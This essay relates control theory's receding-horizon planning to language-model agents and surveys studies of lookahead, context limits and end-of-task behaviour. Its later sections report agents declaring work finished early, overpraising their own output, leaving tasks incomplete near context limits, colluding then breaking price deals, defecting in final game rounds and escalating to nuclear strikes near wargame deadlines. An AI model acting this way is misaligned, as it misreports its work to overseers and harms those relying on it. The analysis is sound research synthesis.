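If the limits keep states and actions within a bounded range, J is also bounded and the last term vanishes as K grows. The planner's long-run average performance is then at least as good as it would be if it stayed at the best steady state, though it may still have heavy early losses. Köhler and colleagues report many examples in which such economic planners do significantly better than controllers that steer to a fixed target, because they may keep moving if that is more profitable. This constant movement is a practical drawback, since people monitoring a plant may mistake large fluctuations for a fault. Industry still mostly uses controllers that steer to a target.

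When prices or weather repeat daily, the best operation is usually a cycle, and the planner can end its plans on the best cycle instead of the best steady state. The guarantee then carries over, but it can fail if the planner chooses a new cycle at every step, because the closed loop then consists of the first moves of different cycles. Köhler and colleagues cite an example in which the result is arbitrarily worse than any one of the cycles. A terminal cost that accounts for the average over the whole cycle fixes this. Without terminal ingredients, a planner whose best operation is a cycle can perform arbitrarily badly even with an arbitrarily long window.

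### Ending with the stock one began with

A modeller who doesn't know what the final stock is worth can require the plan to end with as much stock as it began with. Such a plan can serve as its own fallback because, if conditions repeat, the operator could keep repeating it without running down the stock left for the next window. The modeller needs neither a terminal cost nor a separate calculation of the best steady state.

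Requiring each plan to return the stock to its initial level is wasteful if that level was far from the best one. Suppose the fishing fleet starts with a density of 4.5, well above the best level of 2.75. It plans over windows of 0.1 time units, must restore the density to 4.5 by the end of each, and carries out each plan in full. Its best plan is a short burst of fishing followed by a long wait for the stock to recover. The fleet loses about 0.25 per unit of time, though the fishery could earn 5.1.

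A fleet that replans continuously would avoid this problem. It carries out only the opening burst of each plan, and the next plan has to restore only the lower density left by that burst, so the density falls to 2.75 and stays there. But a requirement that changes with the stock can also lead away from a good level. In the growing stock, a five-step planner that has to end with its present stock consumes 12% in the first step, less than the 16.7% that would keep the stock constant. The stock therefore grows by 5.6%, and the next plan has to preserve the larger amount.

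Requiring storage to end every planning window at a fixed level harms seasonal storage most. If PyPSA's hydrogen store started a quarter full and had to return to that level every 15 days, it could carry no extra energy from summer to winter. The requirement suits a window that covers a full cycle of the weather or the market, provided the store starts at a sensible level. Köhler and colleagues report that planners that consider only cycles through their present state reach the best cycle only under rather restrictive conditions, and that they perform worse in simulation than planners with a separate window before the cycle begins.

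### Are terminal ingredients worth the trouble?

Control theorists disagree about how much to rely on terminal ingredients. David Mayne, a co-author of the textbook by Rawlings and colleagues, defended them in 2013 in *An apologia for stabilising terminal conditions in model predictive control*. The argument for them is that they allow short windows. With a proper terminal cost and constraint, the proof holds for any window length N, and a planner that has one permitted plan at the start is guaranteed to succeed from then on. Performance near the target is also close to optimal. Without terminal ingredients, a planner under hard limits has this guarantee from only some of the states where it can find a plan.

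Köhler and colleagues, who present both sides, think such discussions often neglect tasks in which the target moves. A robot following a camera or a building responding to electricity prices would need a new terminal cost for every possible target. A terminal constraint may also exclude good plans, and an error in it can leave the planner with no permitted plan. A planner without terminal ingredients needs no redesign when the target changes, and with a long enough window it can come as close to the optimum as the designer likes.

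The weighted tail weakens the critics' main objection, because the planner calculates its own terminal cost as it runs. A related method also weakens it, by simulating a known stabilising rule for some steps beyond the plan and including the cost of those steps. The designer still has to show that the tail or the rule works, but only near the target rather than over the whole operating range.

All these proofs depend on a model of how the system responds to each action, and their basic versions assume that the model is exact. In the tripling system, a one-step planner with a terminal weight of 9.11 pushes by −2.70x. If the state actually grows by a factor of 3.5 without control, each step under the planner multiplies it by 0.80, and it still shrinks toward zero. If the true factor is 4, each step multiplies the state by 1.30 and it diverges, even though the planner calculates that the cost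 is falling at every step. Robust versions of the method add a second feedback rule that keeps the real state within a known distance of the predicted one, but they need a limit on the model's error.

The proofs also take the stage cost as given. They show that the planner keeps that cost low, but if the cost omits something the owner cares about, the closed loop can be stable without ever accounting for it.

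The target has to be reachable too. If the plant cannot hold the target, no plan can satisfy a constraint to end there, and the guarantees fail. Köhler and colleagues describe a remedy in which the planner chooses a temporary target along with its plan. The plan must end at the temporary target, which the plant must be able to hold, and the objective penalizes the distance between the temporary target and the real one. A sudden change in the real target then never makes the problem unsolvable. Under suitable conditions on the shape of the problem, the temporary target moves to the best point that the plant can hold, and the plant follows it.

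## Where is the horizon in a language-model agent?

The loop of a language-model agent usually specifies no horizon length N, but four limits could play its part.

| Limit | How it moves | Failure it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of explicit lookahead | Recedes with every action | Exploitation, instability or endless deferral |
| Context window | Counts down, then restarts after a summary or handover | A run-down at the end of each stretch; forgotten plans |
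| Announced budget | Fixed end date | Running down whatever has to last beyond the budget |
| Length of training episodes | Fixed end date in training, possibly receding in use | Habits that cause losses after the point where episodes used to end |

The depth of explicit lookahead is the closest match to N. Some scaffolds have the model imagine the results of several actions, carry out one of them and start again. If such a scaffold scores the last imagined state inaccurately, the agent can fail in all the classical ways, like a controller with a poor terminal cost. Agents without such a scaffold have no explicit lookahead.

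The context window holds a record of the agent's past work, but it may also affect planning. The remaining space shrinks as the agent works, like the time left before a fixed end date, until a summary or a handover to a fresh copy of the model makes room again. An agent that planned only up to that point would resemble the operator who emptied the battery every 12 hours. It might leave half-finished code and no notes for its successor. It could also drop a good plan because the summary omitted it. That would look like time inconsistency, but the cause would be lost information.

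A growing context also slows replanning, because the model must read more text each time. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, measured this in simulated robots and other embodied agents. Between 85.5% and 100% of replanning calls missed their time limit, depending on the setting. Shortening the context and limiting each call's budget reduced the share to between 4.7% and 50%.

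An announced budget, such as 30 turns or one hour, is a fixed end date, so a run-down at the end does harm only if somebody has to maintain the result. If the scaffold grants another 30 turns whenever the agent runs out, the end date keeps moving and the risk of endless deferral returns. Both points assume that the model takes the limit into account, which only experiments can show.

The length of the training episodes is the hardest limit to see from outside. Suppose every episode ended after 50 actions and the reward depended only on the state at that point. Training would not penalise a loss that appears at action 60. In use, a model that cannot tell how far along it is may act at action 500 as it did at action 5, as if the same number of actions remained. Even without planning, it could exploit the end of its horizon, because training would have favoured whatever habits scored best within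 an episode.

### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning has almost no horizon. The paper models it as a greedy policy. In each state s, the agent scores every action a by how good that step looks, û(s, a), and takes the action with the highest score. û need not include any information about later rewards.

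Their first proposition is that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly. For any state in which û ranks action a above action b, there is an environment in which a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward of M one step later. The greedy agent chooses a and receives 0 instead of M, which can be arbitrarily large.

Searching more widely does not help. Beam search keeps the B best partial plans at each step instead of just one. Wang and colleagues add B + 1 decoy actions with a score of 1 and give the good action a score of 0, so the search discards the good action before reaching any reward. Simulating one action further does solve the two-action environment, because the simulation then includes M.

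They also prove a limit on lookahead itself. If an agent simulates k steps and counts everything later as zero, then for a task of H steps there is an environment in which it loses at least

> R · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof places each reward one step beyond the window, so that all choices look equally good, and breaks the ties the wrong way. With H = 31, an agent that looks three steps ahead can miss seven rewards, and one that looks nine steps ahead can miss three. This is terminal-state neglect again.

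These proofs keep the scores fixed while the environment changes. This is a severe restriction, because a greedy policy is optimal if its scores already include the value function. With such scores, b would outrank a as soon as someone placed a reward behind it. The propositions therefore show that greedy choice is unsafe when the scores are bad, but they don't show how bad a language model's scores are.

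Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, measured this in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent must find, clean, heat and place objects. They gave models four candidate actions at each of 1,590 decision points and had them rate each action from 1 to 9 without simulating anything. A choice was correct if it was the first step of a shortest complete plan, as computed by a classical planning program that knew where every object was. Random choice would have been correct about 26% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, the default model in Wang and colleagues' experiments, chose correctly 67.7% of the time. The newer Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B both reached 85.3%.

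The newer models' scores thus contain a good deal of information about later steps, even though the models choose greedily. However, the test was fairly easy, because one of the four candidates was always impossible to carry out and the typical remaining plan had only three steps.

### The trap experiment

Wang and colleagues tested their claim on question answering with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. The agent starts at an entity named in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer. For each question, the experimenters supplied a part of the graph certain to contain a path to the answer, so missing information could not cause a failure.

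They compared their own planner, FLARE, with greedy choice, a beam search that kept eight partial plans, and a two-step lookahead. FLARE uses Monte Carlo tree search, the same method the simulated procrastinator used.

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions.
2. The planner runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep.
3. A language model scores whole simulated paths by comparing them with one another.
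4. The planner passes these scores back to the actions that began the paths, carries out the best first action, and plans again.

FLARE is thus a receding-horizon planner with N = 3. Its score for a path can include a judgement, made by the model that compares paths, of how promising the last state looks, as well as the three rewards. That judgement can serve as a terminal value.

The experimenters then looked for traps at the first step. A trap is an action that ranks near the top by the greedy agent's score but leads somewhere much worse than another available action, such as a part of the graph from which the agent can't reach the answer.

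| Method | Trap chosen first | Average step of first error | Success after a first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first two steps of lookahead. The differences between the methods disappeared when the experimenters forced a correct first action, and every method failed when they forced a trap. FLARE also raised accuracy on the ComplexWebQuestions benchmark from 59.8% with single-step choice to 71.8%, averaged over four models and two agent frameworks. In some comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE did better than the much stronger GPT-4o choosing one step at a time.

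The experimenters used the greedy agent's own score to pick the traps, so a greedy agent was bound to choose many of them, and the 55.6% figure does not estimate how often agents fall into traps in general. The comparison between methods is more informative, but the setting unusually favours lookahead. Questions in this benchmark typically need two to four links, and those in another, WebQSP, need only one or two, so a three-step window often reaches the end of the task, where there is no later loss to neglect. Because a path always exists, the agent also never has to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing.

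### A planner and a trained policy

The same group also ran 200 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The baseline was ReAct, a common scaffold in which the model alternates between written reasoning and single actions.

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.3% |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
| ReAct with tree search, carrying out the whole plan | 73.5% |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning, with written reasoning | 77.4% |
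| ReAct with FLARE, replanning after each action | 77.8% |

Wang and colleagues take the gap between 73.5% and 77.8% as evidence for replanning at every step. The gap is about nine tasks out of 200, and each figure has a sampling error of roughly six points either way.

The trained policy is a bigger problem for their claim, since it comes within half a point of FLARE without any search program. They say this policy has partial lookahead and makes partial use of later outcomes, because its written reasoning can explore an action's consequences. If so, reasoning need not be greedy. A model that writes "if I take the pan now, my hands will be full at the fridge" is looking ahead in text, and training can reward it for doing so. Training can also store long-range value in the model directly, so that it favors actions that usually lead to good results much later.

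Newer models also need less help. In Chen and Chen's experiments, Qwen3.8-27B completed 74.6% of 134 unseen ALFWorld games without lookahead or comparison of candidate actions. The prompts and step limits differed, so this figure is only loosely comparable with ReAct's 61.3%.

FLARE still failed on many questions. Wang and colleagues classified 50 failed attempts by hand for each method and dataset. With greedy choice and beam search, most failures began with an attractive but harmful early action. With FLARE, a larger share came from looping or stopping before reaching the answer, though some increase in these shares was inevitable once early mistakes became rarer. The looping resembles a closed-loop system that never settles, and FLARE does not require each new plan to improve on the previous one, as stability proofs for controllers do. The experiment does not show whether this missing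 requirement causes the looping.

### Agents that simulate before they act

Developers have built explicit lookahead into web agents since at least *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), which introduced WebDreamer. A language model describes how a web page would change after each candidate action, imagines a next action, and repeats this to a chosen depth. The agent then carries out the first action of the best imagined path. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) similarly shows the model an imagined path of several steps and prompts it for exactly one action.

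In practice, the windows are very short. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) gives the number of model calls as one reason. A planner that imagines one step for each of K actions needs K + 2 calls per step, so with five candidates it needs seven times as many as ReAct. Imagined states also become less reliable with depth, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that WebDreamer's performance degrades as the horizon grows.

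Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, copy model predictive control most openly. Their agent proposes several actions, predicts the next observation for each, and has a language model assign each prediction a cost C between 0 and 100 for lack of progress and for risk. It then weights the actions in proportion to

> exp(−C/λ), with λ = 10.

Two actions with costs of 20 and 30 would get weights of 73% and 27%. In a final call, the model receives the weights and picks an action or writes a new one. The agent then carries out that action and begins again.

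This agent has two horizons. It plans over a receding window of one step, but its stated objective is to finish within a fixed number of steps, 30 in the experiments. The cost must account for everything after the next observation, so it acts as a terminal cost. The inputs to the cost include the history but not the number of steps left. An evaluator that always rewarded gathering a little more information could keep the agent exploring until the step limit.

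With Gemma-4-26B, the agent completed 65.7% of ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt, compared with 20.1% for ReAct. With Qwen3.5-9B on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it did slightly worse than ReAct (32.2% against 34.4%). It also keeps a memory of earlier experience, so not all of its gains come from lookahead.

Chen and Chen found another reason to doubt that such gains come from foresight. They kept the planner the same and changed only the note the model read about each candidate action. At single decisions, a note giving the true next observation raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, while one giving the model's own prediction changed it by −1.2 to +0.1 points. Over whole games, however, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3% with its own predictions, about as high as with true observations (88.8%).

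When the agent went where a prediction placed an object it was looking for, the object was there only 32% of the time. But a note that only listed what the agent had last seen at each place raised its success rate to 87.3%. The simulations therefore seem to have helped mainly by repeating information the model already had. Simulating further ahead may improve an agent's performance without extending its planning horizon.

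A good simulator does not guarantee foresight either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment. With the copy, six models did worse on average across four agent tasks and one did the same. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of cases, and its average success rose only from 47% to 48%, although its success at crossing a frozen lake, one of the tasks, rose from 77% to 89%. Llama 4 Maverick used it almost every time and fell from 35% to 27%. Agents that used the copy frequently often got stuck in loops, replanning without making progress, and forcing the models to simulate made the results even worse.

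### Forecasts in software agents

Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) write in *ANTE* that most coding agents never look ahead explicitly. They describe an agent that fixes one failing test and submits its edit, which breaks another test that had been passing. To address this, they train the model to write a forecast before each action, such as whether a test will pass, and to check it against what happens. Forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% during training.

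On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, the full method raised Qwen3-32B's score from 25.0% to 57.2%. A matched agent trained without forecasts reached about 51%, so forecasting added about six points, and most of the improvement came from training without explicit lookahead. This fits the ALFWorld result, where a trained policy nearly matched a planner.

Tests have a horizon because they cover only part of what a change affects. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that pass every test in the agent's own repository but break a service elsewhere. An agent trained only on local tests gets no signal to avoid such damage. This horizon limits the scope of the tests rather than the time they cover, but losses beyond it go unscored in the same way.

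A model trained to predict which other components a change would break had an F1 score of 0.571 on synthetic systems, compared with 0.431 for a method that follows known dependencies. F1 penalizes both missed breakages and false alarms. The agent can use these predictions much as a planner uses a terminal cost. If leaving a component broken is ten times as bad as adapting it in advance, the agent should adapt it whenever the predicted chance of breakage exceeds 10%.

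### Planning inside the model

A model without a planning scaffold might still look ahead in its activations, the internal numbers from which it produces each token. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in Qwen3-32B and in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on their tasks, in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answer from activations recorded before the model finished reasoning.

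In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. On questions of common knowledge, the probe could often detect a rough answer much earlier. The probes were mostly poor at predicting how long the reasoning would be. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic horizon".

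This shows that the models do not know the answer in advance, but they could still have a plan. Someone who intends to count every digit and then report the result has a complete plan, but cannot know the answer until they finish counting.

The evidence for planning over a few words is better. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether Qwen3 models could choose correctly between "a" and "an" before naming a profession, such as accountant. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. When writing rhyming couplets, even the large models did not plan backwards by choosing the rhyme first and then building the line towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhymes, although earlier work had found backward planning in Claude on the same task.

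Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence of lookahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information that a probe can detect from information that the model uses. Researchers test for use by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes. Models can also be trained to look ahead internally. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), models trained to extend their hidden activations several steps ahead before writing did better at Sudoku than models trained only to predict the next token.

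These experiments covered planning within a line of verse, a puzzle or a single answer, mostly in small models, so they provide little evidence about the horizon of an agent that takes hundreds of actions. An agent also loses any plan held only in its activations when a summary replaces its history.

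## Do language-model agents behave differently as the end approaches?

A planner with a fixed end date runs down its stock in the last steps. If a language-model agent plans towards some limit, its behaviour should also change as the limit approaches. The timing of the change should depend on the limit the model predicts, even if that prediction is wrong.

A decline late in a long task is not enough to show that an agent shares the failures of receding-horizon planning. The agent may have lost information when a summary replaced its history. It may be imitating people, who also rush before deadlines. Training with a maximum length may have taught it to submit something before the cut-off. The work may also have become too hard. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know whether the developer told the model about the limit, the model inferred it, or the model had no sign of it.

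### Work left for the next session

A large programming job does not fit into one context window, so the scaffold divides it into sessions. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described what went wrong when Claude worked this way on requests such as building a copy of the claude.ai website. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature, leaving it undocumented. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent a good deal of time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much already existed and declare the job done.

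The agent had not planned to stop with features half-finished. Its failure is closer to that of the car that braked too late for the wall than to terminal-state neglect, although it does leave the next session in a bad position. An agent exploiting the end of its horizon would skip the tests and documentation while it still had room for them, and Anthropic does not report that. The early declarations of success are even simpler to explain, since each session starts without any memory of the earlier ones and cannot tell from the existing code what is missing.

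Anthropic's remedy relied mostly on written records. The first session sets up a start-up script, a progress log and a version history. It also turns the request into a list of features, more than 200 for the website, each with steps for testing it and each marked as failing. Every later session makes incremental progress, updates the log and leaves the code in a "clean state", with no major bugs and in good enough order for a developer to start on something new. The clean-state requirement acts as a terminal constraint on each session, while the feature list keeps the goal from getting lost. In a later account of scientific work, Anthropic recommends that the log also record failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them.

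These are engineers' reports, and they don't include how often sessions failed before and after the change. Anthropic also introduced the list, the log and the clean-state rule together, so nobody can tell which helped.

Agents can also stop too early because they overrate their own work, a problem unrelated to sessions. This may happen as easily with 90% of the budget left as with 10%. In a March 2026 post on building whole applications, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person finds it obviously mediocre. Its engineers therefore had a separate agent click through the running program and check it against criteria the two agents had agreed on before any code was written. In a music program built this way, the second agent found a recording button that switched on and off but captured no sound. The second agent itself needed several rounds of tuning,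 because at first it would find real faults and then talk itself into approving the work.

### Wrapping up before the context limit

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) provides better evidence of an agent reacting to an expected end. Devin is Cognition's software-engineering agent. As Sonnet 4.5 approached the limit of its context window, it summarised its progress and became quicker to settle on a fix and close the task. It also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it still had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, but gave very precise estimates. Developers call this "context anxiety", though the name describes only what the model does.

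Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop it, so Cognition had to repeat them at the end. Its engineers then found it easier to switch on a version with a one-million-token window and cap Devin's use at 200,000 tokens. When Devin reached that cap, the model still seemed to have 800,000 tokens left, and it worked normally.

This comes close to a controlled experiment. The model had at most 200,000 tokens of text in context with either window, so neither lost information nor the general difficulty of long texts explains the difference well. The main change was where the model's window appeared to end. Cognition does not say whether Devin gave the model a count of its remaining tokens, but the wrong estimates suggest that the model was at least partly inferring the limit. The post gives no rates, and the long-window version was a beta that may have differed in other ways.

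The trick works like the battery schedule that covers 28 hours, of which the operator carries out only the first 24. The wrapping-up is a leaving arc, and Cognition moved it into a part of the plan that the agent never reaches.

Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more notes as the window filled, and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem itself, which suggests it gave some weight to what came after the window. But the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and performance fell when Cognition relied on them instead of its own memory system. The model apparently misjudged what its successor would need.

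Anthropic's March 2026 post describes Sonnet 4.5 wrapping up early in the same way. Summarising the history and letting the same agent continue did not reliably stop this, but starting a fresh agent with an empty context window and a structured handover from the previous agent did. Summarising also frees space in the window, so free space alone cannot explain the difference. Perhaps the model reacted to signs in the summary that a long job was well advanced, but Anthropic did not test this.

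The next models seem to have stopped doing this. According to the same post, Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, and the engineers dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes slightly further, calling the behaviour "gone" and the resets no longer useful. Opus 4.6 later worked coherently for more than two hours on one program without anyone dividing the job into stages. None of these accounts includes a measured rate of the behaviour.

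However, the November 2025 post reports that Opus 4.5 still fell short when it worked across many context windows from a brief request. If both accounts are right, the bad handovers continued after the early wrap-up disappeared, so the two problems probably have different causes.

Imitation of human deadlines can't fully explain the wrap-up, since Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both learned from human writing and only one of them did it much. Something in their later training is a more likely cause. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 ran many tool calls in parallel early in its context window and became more cautious near the limit. It inferred that training had made the model sensitive to how many tokens its calls would produce. A model trained under a length limit could well learn both habits. But Cognition was inferring this from the model's behavior, and training that rewarded finished answers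 of any kind might produce a similar habit.

### Code that later steps must build on

An agent can also make its later work harder when it sees no limit approaching. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation or any later specification. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches source code. The program has to handle only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++ as well, and the fifth checkpoint adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes every part of the program specifically for Python at the start has to rewrite much of it later.

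Besides running tests, the experimenters measured how far complexity had piled up in a few large functions. They gave each function a mass of

> (number of independent paths through the function) × √(lines of code),

and defined erosion as the share of total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. A function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have the same mass together, so a program consisting of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

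Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Complexity also tends to build up in code written by people, but more slowly. Erosion rose in 53% of the histories of 473 open-source Python projects, and the typical increase per step was about a fifth of the agents'. In one problem, Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, copying almost the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing one helper function.

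One might expect the tests to keep passing while the code underneath decays. In fact they got worse too.

| Measure, averaged over models | Start of problem | End of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Core tests: pass rate | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Other functionality tests: pass rate | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Error-handling tests: pass rate | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Functions with at least 10 paths | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Cost of a checkpoint | 1 | 2.2 |

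No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues also cite *EvoClaw*, a benchmark that chains 98 steps of software development, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

This could be terminal-state neglect, with each checkpoint as a short planning window and the state of the code as the stock that the agent runs down. The standard prompt partly supports this reading. Its only instructions are to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies, so an agent that treats each checkpoint as the last is following them. The short horizon then comes from the task, and extensible code adds nothing to that checkpoint's score.

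Inability explains much of the same evidence. When the experimenters told GPT 5.3 Codex, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 to avoid specific kinds of bad code, average erosion fell by 34% to 58%. GPT 5.4's code then improved over the checkpoints, but the other two models' code still deteriorated at much the same rate as before. GPT 5.5 also passed all tests at only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%. Requiring a written plan first also lowered erosion, but again somewhat reduced strict correctness. If neglect were the only problem, a clear instruction about quality should have slowed the decay, though these prompts only asked for cleaner code and didn't mention that more features would follow.

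Pass rates may also have fallen because later checkpoints are harder, whatever code the agent starts from. To separate this effect from that of the agent's earlier code, an experimenter could replace that code halfway through with a well-structured version that does the same things. If the agent then did much better on the next checkpoint, the old code was the cause. Orlanski and colleagues kept each agent's own code throughout because they wanted to observe how early decisions accumulate.

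### A business with a closing balance

In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with unreliable suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives the score as the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The original Vending-Bench scored net worth, which also counted unsold stock at its wholesale price. Under the newer rule, unsold stock has a terminal value of zero.

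To see how this affects the best policy, suppose cans cost $1 wholesale, the machine sells 30 − 10p cans a day at a price of p dollars, and 60 cans are in stock with three days left.

| Price | Cans sold in three days | Cash received | Cans left | Cash plus stock at wholesale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 30 | $60.00 | 30 | $90.00 |
| $1.50 | 45 | $67.50 | 15 | $82.50 |

An agent scored on cash should cut its price to $1.50, while one scored on net worth should stay at $2.00. The first agent should also stop reordering once new stock would arrive too late to sell. Anyone who then took over the business would find an almost empty machine. The agent would have done what it was scored on, and the error would lie with whoever chose the closing balance to measure the health of the business.

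It is harder to tell whether current models sell off their stock. Andon Labs' conference presentation (AI Engineer, 2026) includes a chart of balances over the simulated year. Claude Opus 4.7 finishes highest, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which overtakes Claude Fable 5 late in the run. A late gain could come from a sell-off or from better trading, and telling which would require the stock on the last day and the dates of the final orders. The same presentation puts a run at about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for a typical task in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, so an agent could do well for nearly the whole run and still behave differently near the end.

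Ordinary opportunism is easy to mistake for an effect of the ending. In the competitive version, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its two rivals, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Undercutting a rival who keeps to the agreement can be profitable at any time of the year, and "soon" hardly suggests the last days of December.

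### The last round of a repeated game

Repeated games give the cleanest evidence, because the experimenter can state the number of rounds and the best last move is easy to calculate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests models on a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does.

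A player who defects in round 10, the last round, cannot be punished for it later. Two perfectly rational players would therefore both defect in that round. Since nothing they did in round 9 could change this, they would defect in round 9 too, and so on back to the first round. But always defecting is not the best strategy against a player who can be expected to return cooperation. Tit-for-tat, a common fixed strategy, cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

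| Play against tit-for-tat | Points over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 |
| Cooperate for eight rounds, then defect twice | 30 |
| Defect throughout | 14 |

Affonso tested 25 models against one another and against fixed strategies. The prompt in the prisoner's dilemma gave the total number of rounds and the full history of play. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1, more than 54% of the time through round 9, and never in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost 100% and cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 58.9% of the time. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

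Gemini's last move is a nearly pure case of end-of-horizon exploitation. Its play changed in one round, with the same opponents and only one more line of history, so lost information or growing difficulty is very unlikely to be the cause. The models' written reasoning changed at the same point, from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". But the move is also correct if only points in this game matter. Claude's behaviour loses it points, and Affonso suggests that either cooperation is an aim in itself for these models or they do not apply backward induction here. Part of the decline in Claude's cooperation from round 1 may be unrelated to the ending, because some opponents defect early and a player that responds to them will cooperate less in every later round.

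Imitating people does not explain these numbers well, because human players typically still cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round, more often than Gemini 3 Pro and much less often than Claude.

Smaller and older models can react to the word "finite" without reacting to the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters play a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the group receives 1.6 in total. People usually contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds.

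The Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models contributed more when the prompt described a game of indefinite length than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. They did not defect in the final round even when Teo explicitly marked it. Teo concludes that the models recognise the type of game and match their level of cooperation to it, without working backwards from the end. The lack of a last-round effect in these models is better evidence that they cannot reason backwards than that they care about the other players. Gemini's sharp change suggests that some newer models can reason backwards, though the two studies used different games and prompts.

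### Crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action from a ladder that ran from surrender to full nuclear war. Nine games had no explicit deadline, and twelve had one announced in the scenario. The results below exclude games in which a model played against itself.

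| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where the use of tactical nuclear weapons starts at 450 and full nuclear war is 1,000. In one game with a deadline at turn 20, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign (725). A random accident built into the simulation escalated this to full nuclear war. In a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead at turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

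Half the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it, while the others ended in early knockouts. If restraint means certain defeat at the deadline, a losing player gains from any escalation that might succeed, and the game ends before the player has to deal with the aftermath. Escalating near the deadline is therefore a sensible gamble under the rules of the game. A government using such a model for advice, however, would care a great deal about what happened after turn 20.

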